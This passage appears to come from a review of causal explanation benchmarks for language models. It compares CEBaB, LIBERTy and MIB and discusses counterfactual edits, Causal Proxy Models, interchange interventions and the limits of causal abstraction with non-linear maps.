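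Toker and colleagues reply that the benchmark has to measure what influences the model, so it doesn't matter whether real nurses' departments depend on gender in this way. The difference between the model's outputs on the two texts is indeed real, but the equations decide which second text to compare with the first. With other equations the woman might have stayed in psychiatry, and the "true" effect of gender on the same prediction would have been different. LIBERTy's effects are exact for a world that its designers chose, whereas CEBaB approximates effects in the real one. A careful edit may be more useful to someone who wants to know how a model reacts to the mention of gender alone.

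The error scores can't be compared between these papers, and only rankings within one experiment are informative. Approx scores 0.58 in Gat and colleagues' experiments and 0.45 on LIBERTy, but this doesn't mean it worked better on LIBERTy, because the number of possible answers alone can produce a gap this large. The three distances that Abraham and colleagues report for Approx on BERT average 0.62 with five possible ratings, 0.52 with three and 0.38 with two. CEBaB's main task has five possible answers, while LIBERTy's tasks have three. The papers also use different models, and LIBERTy's matching methods average over three matches.

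### Models' accounts of their own answers

Large language models can also explain their own outputs, and tests such as *Walk the Talk?* check those explanations against measured effects. Any such test needs altered texts, which raises the same question of who should write them.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, use the model under study to write the edited texts. The model first classifies a set of texts and names the concepts that separate its answers. It then rewrites each text repeatedly, for example to make a patient's sensitivity to light count less towards migraine. The method keeps a rewrite only if the model itself judges that the intended concept has changed and that no more than one or two others have. An algorithm then uses these rewrites to draw a graph of which concepts influence each other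 and the answer.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to three models, using LIBERTy's disease texts among other data. They found that the concepts directly linked to a node in the graph predicted it better than other sets of concepts. The models named similar concepts on the synthetic data, but their concepts differed on natural texts. Since there is no true graph to compare with, they tested how well the graphs predict and how stable they are. They did not check a model's stated reasons against independently measured effects. The model chooses the concepts, writes the counterfactuals and decides which are valid, so if it misjudges its own edits in a consistent way, the graph can be stable and predictive but wrong.

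## What the result says about causes inside a model

All the benchmark scores discussed so far depend on a model's outputs for different texts. If BERT's rating falls when an editor rewrites a review to make the food bad, the food affects the rating. This doesn't show which part of the network carries the information about food, or how that part changes the rating. Two networks that give the same output for every text have the same measured effects on CEBaB, even if they work differently inside.

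Approx does not use the model's internal states, yet it did about as well as the best methods that do. A good score is therefore not evidence that a method has found a cause inside the model. A bad score could be more informative, because anyone who knew which internal state represents the food could change that state and measure the effect on the rating. But TCAV and ConceptSHAP also lacked the direction of the change, so their bad scores are only weak evidence about whether they had found the right states.

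*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that shares three authors with CEBaB, makes the same distinction and uses CEBaB as a worked example. It starts with a large causal model that contains the four concepts, the review, the network's internal states and the rating. It then removes everything except the food concept and the rating, which leaves a single arrow from food to rating. It classes this as a behavioural evaluation, which treats the network as a function from inputs to outputs.

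### Finding a concept and showing that the network uses it

A common way to study a network's internal state is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from that state. The invented classifier described earlier gives five stars for good food and two for bad food, whatever the service. If half of the reviews praise the service and half complain about it, a probe that can detect only the food quality will still predict the service correctly 80% of the time, because good food and good service usually occur together. The network might also store the service quality separately and never use it. The probe would then be right every time, but changing the stored value would not affect the rating.

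*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* notes that probes can't guarantee that the information they find affects the model's behaviour. Showing that it does probably takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal state. INLP intervenes by deleting a concept. Geiger and colleagues point out that such deletions test whether a model uses a concept but not how it uses it. Their causal model of a deletion has a variable for whether the concept has been erased, but none for the concept's value.

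Causal abstraction is a more demanding standard. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network's internal states. The basic test is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state on one input with the corresponding part from another input.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a classifier computes

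rating = 3 + food + service

where each concept counts +1 if positive, −1 if negative and 0 if unknown. Review A praises the lobster and complains about the waiter, so its rating is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. Review B complains about the lobster and praises the waiter, and also gets 3. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on review B and record the state that supposedly carries the food.
2. Run the network on review A, but put the recorded state in place of its own and let the later layers finish the computation.
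3. Compare the output with the hypothesis, which predicts 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 star.

If the network outputs one star, that is evidence that the state carries information about the food. If the state carries information about the service instead, the rating rises to five. The rating stays at three if the state has no influence, and it is also three if the state carries both concepts, because the network then gives review B's rating. The two unaltered reviews are both rated three, so their ratings are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

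One swap can match the prediction by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share that match, called interchange intervention accuracy. A Stanford AI Lab blog post illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers, and notes that a network can be perfect on ordinary inputs and still fail. The post adds that large networks are hard to test because an astronomical number of states, and combinations of states, might correspond to a given variable. One way to avoid this search is to train the network to represent each concept in a place chosen in advance.

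### Causal Proxy Models

In 2022, Wu and colleagues took this approach by training a second network, the proxy *P*, to imitate the classifier *N* on both the original reviews and their counterfactuals. *P* starts as a copy of *N*, and *N* stays fixed.

The first training objective is plain imitation:

*P*(*x*) ≈ *N*(*x*)

The ≈ stands for a penalty that grows as the two sets of star probabilities move apart. The second objective concerns the counterfactual text *x′*, and has two versions. In the input version, the proxy reads the original review followed by a new, artificial word that stands for a change such as "food becomes negative":

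*P*(*x* with the artificial word) ≈ *N*(*x′*)

The artificial word means nothing at first, and the proxy learns its meaning from the training pairs. In the hidden-state version, the change reaches the proxy through an interchange intervention:

*P*(*x* with the food state from *s*) ≈ *N*(*x′*)

Here *s* is any training review with negative food, and it may differ from *x* in every other way. The swapped state is the proxy's only source of information about the change in food, so training pushes the food information that affects the rating into that state. It also tends to push other information out, because the service in *s* is irrelevant to the right answer for *x′*. For BERT, the state for each concept is a block of 192 numbers in the tenth of twelve layers. A further objective trains the model so that each concept's label can be predicted from its block, which helps slightly.

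To explain a new review, the method needs no edited version of it:

predicted effect = *P*(*x* with the food state from *s*) − *N*(*x*)

Training needs counterfactuals. Wu and colleagues used either 19,684 pairs of texts from CEBaB's human edits or 74,574 pairs in which a matched review, chosen much as Approx chooses one, replaced the human edit. The table gives the errors for BERT. Its first row combines the 2022 comparison's best score on each distance measure, regardless of method.

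| Method | Counterfactuals available | L2 distance | Cosine distance (direction) | Norm difference (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier scores | None | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Approx | Human edits | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Proxy, input version | Matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, input version | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
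| Proxy, hidden-state version | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The proxies trained on human edits cut the L2 error by about 40%. Adding the same edits to S-Learner's training data only lowered its L2 error from 0.74 to 0.73, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mostly from training on counterfactual behaviour, not from more data. But S-Learner is a weak control because it reduces every review to four labels and can't learn much from additional texts. The proxy trained on matched reviews is better evidence. It beat all the earlier scores without any human edits, probably because it learned from many matched reviews, whose peculiarities averaged out.

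The proxies trained on human edits may lose their lead on other benchmarks, as generated counterfactuals did on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues did not test proxies on that benchmark.

The two versions of the proxy score almost the same, although only the hidden-state version assigns each concept a place in the network. GPT-3 did about as well at explaining RoBERTa without access to RoBERTa's internal states. It wrote a counterfactual text after seeing six example pairs of human edits. Its errors were 0.48 on L2, 0.39 on direction and 0.28 on size, compared with 0.47, 0.39 and 0.29 for the hidden-state proxy. CEBaB's scores therefore don't show which methods, even among the best, have found an internal cause.

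Other experiments by Wu and colleagues give more evidence about the internal states. When they chose the source review *s* at random, without requiring the right concept value, the direction error for RoBERTa rose from 0.39 to 0.57, so the block must carry information about the concept. They also traced which words influence the rating through each block, using a review that mentions loud music, friendly waiters and delicious pasta. "Loud" was the most important word for noise. For service, "friendly" and "waiter" scored highly, but so did "delicious", so the separation was incomplete.

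### Explaining one model with another

A proxy that stores information about food in a known place doesn't show that the original model does. Wu and colleagues tried the same swaps in the original BERT, without any proxy training, and the errors were 0.80 on L2, 0.86 on direction and 0.76 on size, about the same as always predicting no effect. The proxy's training had therefore created the arrangement that made the swaps work. But the swapped blocks were ones that suited the trained proxies, so BERT might still store the information about food somewhere else, or spread it over several blocks.

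Wu and colleagues reply that the proxy can replace the original. The hidden-state proxy for BERT has a macro-F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for BERT itself, and the proxy for RoBERTa scores 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the original. The proxies also explain their own behaviour more accurately than that of the originals. For the RoBERTa proxy, the errors in explaining its own behaviour fall to 0.37 on L2, 0.29 on direction and 0.23 on size.

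Deploying the proxy in place of the original model is a good solution for a developer who is free to choose between them. The explanation then concerns the model in use, and swapping one of its internal states has roughly the same effect as rewriting the review, which is evidence that the state carries the concept's effect. But this doesn't help an auditor who has to explain decisions the original model has already made. Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and the proxy's internal states are not evidence about the original's.

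### Testing claims about internal variables directly

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that does score claims about internal states. In one of its two tracks, each method is given a hypothesis about the steps a language model takes to solve a task and has to find the states that correspond to a variable in that hypothesis. In one task, the variable is the carried digit in addition. The model computes 17 + 25, where the ones add up to 12 and a 1 is carried. If the supposed carry state is replaced with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

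The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1, in percent, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search trains directions in the model's internal space so that swaps along them have the effects the hypothesis predicts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite an internal state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the rows marked "selected", the method picks the most useful features or neurons.

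| Method | Position of the correct answer | Carried digit | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 74 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 69 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 55 | 38 | 64 |
| Whole internal state | 47 | 35 | 53 |

Alignment search did best overall, and sparse-autoencoder features were no better than raw neurons. On CEBaB, too, a popular and more elaborate method failed to beat a simple alternative. Alignment search also had more information than the other methods, as Approx and S-Learner did on CEBaB. Mueller and colleagues call its success unsurprising because it was the only method that used the hypothesis to learn its features, rather than only to select among existing ones.

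But the two benchmarks test different things. Approx can't be scored on this track of MIB, because it doesn't identify any internal state. A low score on MIB is also harder to interpret than one on CEBaB, where the change in the rating exists whether or not a method predicts it. On the carried digit, the results for another model, Gemma 2, were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may represent it in a form that these methods can't find.

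MIB doesn't use CEBaB's data. Mueller and colleagues cite CEBaB only in passing, among benchmarks for model editing, which is odd because its main task is to estimate effects. The researchers behind causal abstraction use CEBaB mainly to illustrate their theory and to test Causal Proxy Models. Their later evidence about internal variables comes from other tasks.

### When the mapping does the work

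Interchange interventions also have a weakness, because the test becomes trivial if researchers don't limit the maps they use. To swap a variable spread over many neurons, they map the internal state to new coordinates, make the swap there and map the result back. Alignment search uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with a sufficiently complex map, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

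The proof needs further assumptions, mainly that different inputs always lead to different internal states and that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that would produce it. Under the first assumption, the internal state identifies the input, so a complex enough map can compute the value of any variable from the state and give that value its own coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can return an internal state that makes the network produce the required answer. In the restaurant example, such a map could make a classifier appear to add up food and service even if it reached its ratings in a different way.

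Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. Their language models had to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. With complex maps, even models with random weights, which can't do the task, reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training, so the map had partly memorised its training data. Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

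That seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small networks do have non-linear representations. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesised variable. More flexible maps raise the risk, for example by making it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

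CEBaB is less exposed to this problem, because an explanation method has to predict effects on held-out reviews, and the mapping from its predictions to the measured effects can't be adjusted. But training a Causal Proxy Model can create the internal variable that a swap then detects, much as a flexible map can without changing the network.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about language models into three levels. Associational claims are about whether two things occur together, interventional claims are about the average effect of changing one on the other, and counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a particular case. They argue that evidence for one level doesn't support claims at the next, and that counterfactual claims about a model's internal states are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.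 In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

The measures in CEBaB fit this scheme well: CONEXP is an association, CaCE is the effect of an intervention, and ICaCE is a counterfactual. The edit pairs are a form of controlled supervision, and Joshi and colleagues describe a similar need for such supervision when studying features inside models. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, as with food and service, a method that learns from those changes can't identify which internal feature corresponds to sentiment and which to topic.

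Researchers can change a state inside a network and rerun the same input, so they don't need a counterfactual text. But it is hard to know whether the new state differs from the original only in the intended concept.

CEBaB's edit pairs could also help test for causes inside BERT itself rather than a proxy. A researcher could use alignment search to look for a state in the original BERT that represents food, then copy that state from the model's run on an edited review into its run on the original review. If only the food differs between the two texts, the swap should reproduce the change in rating that CEBaB measured, and if only the service differs, the rating should stay the same. Any unintended changes in the edits would still affect the result.
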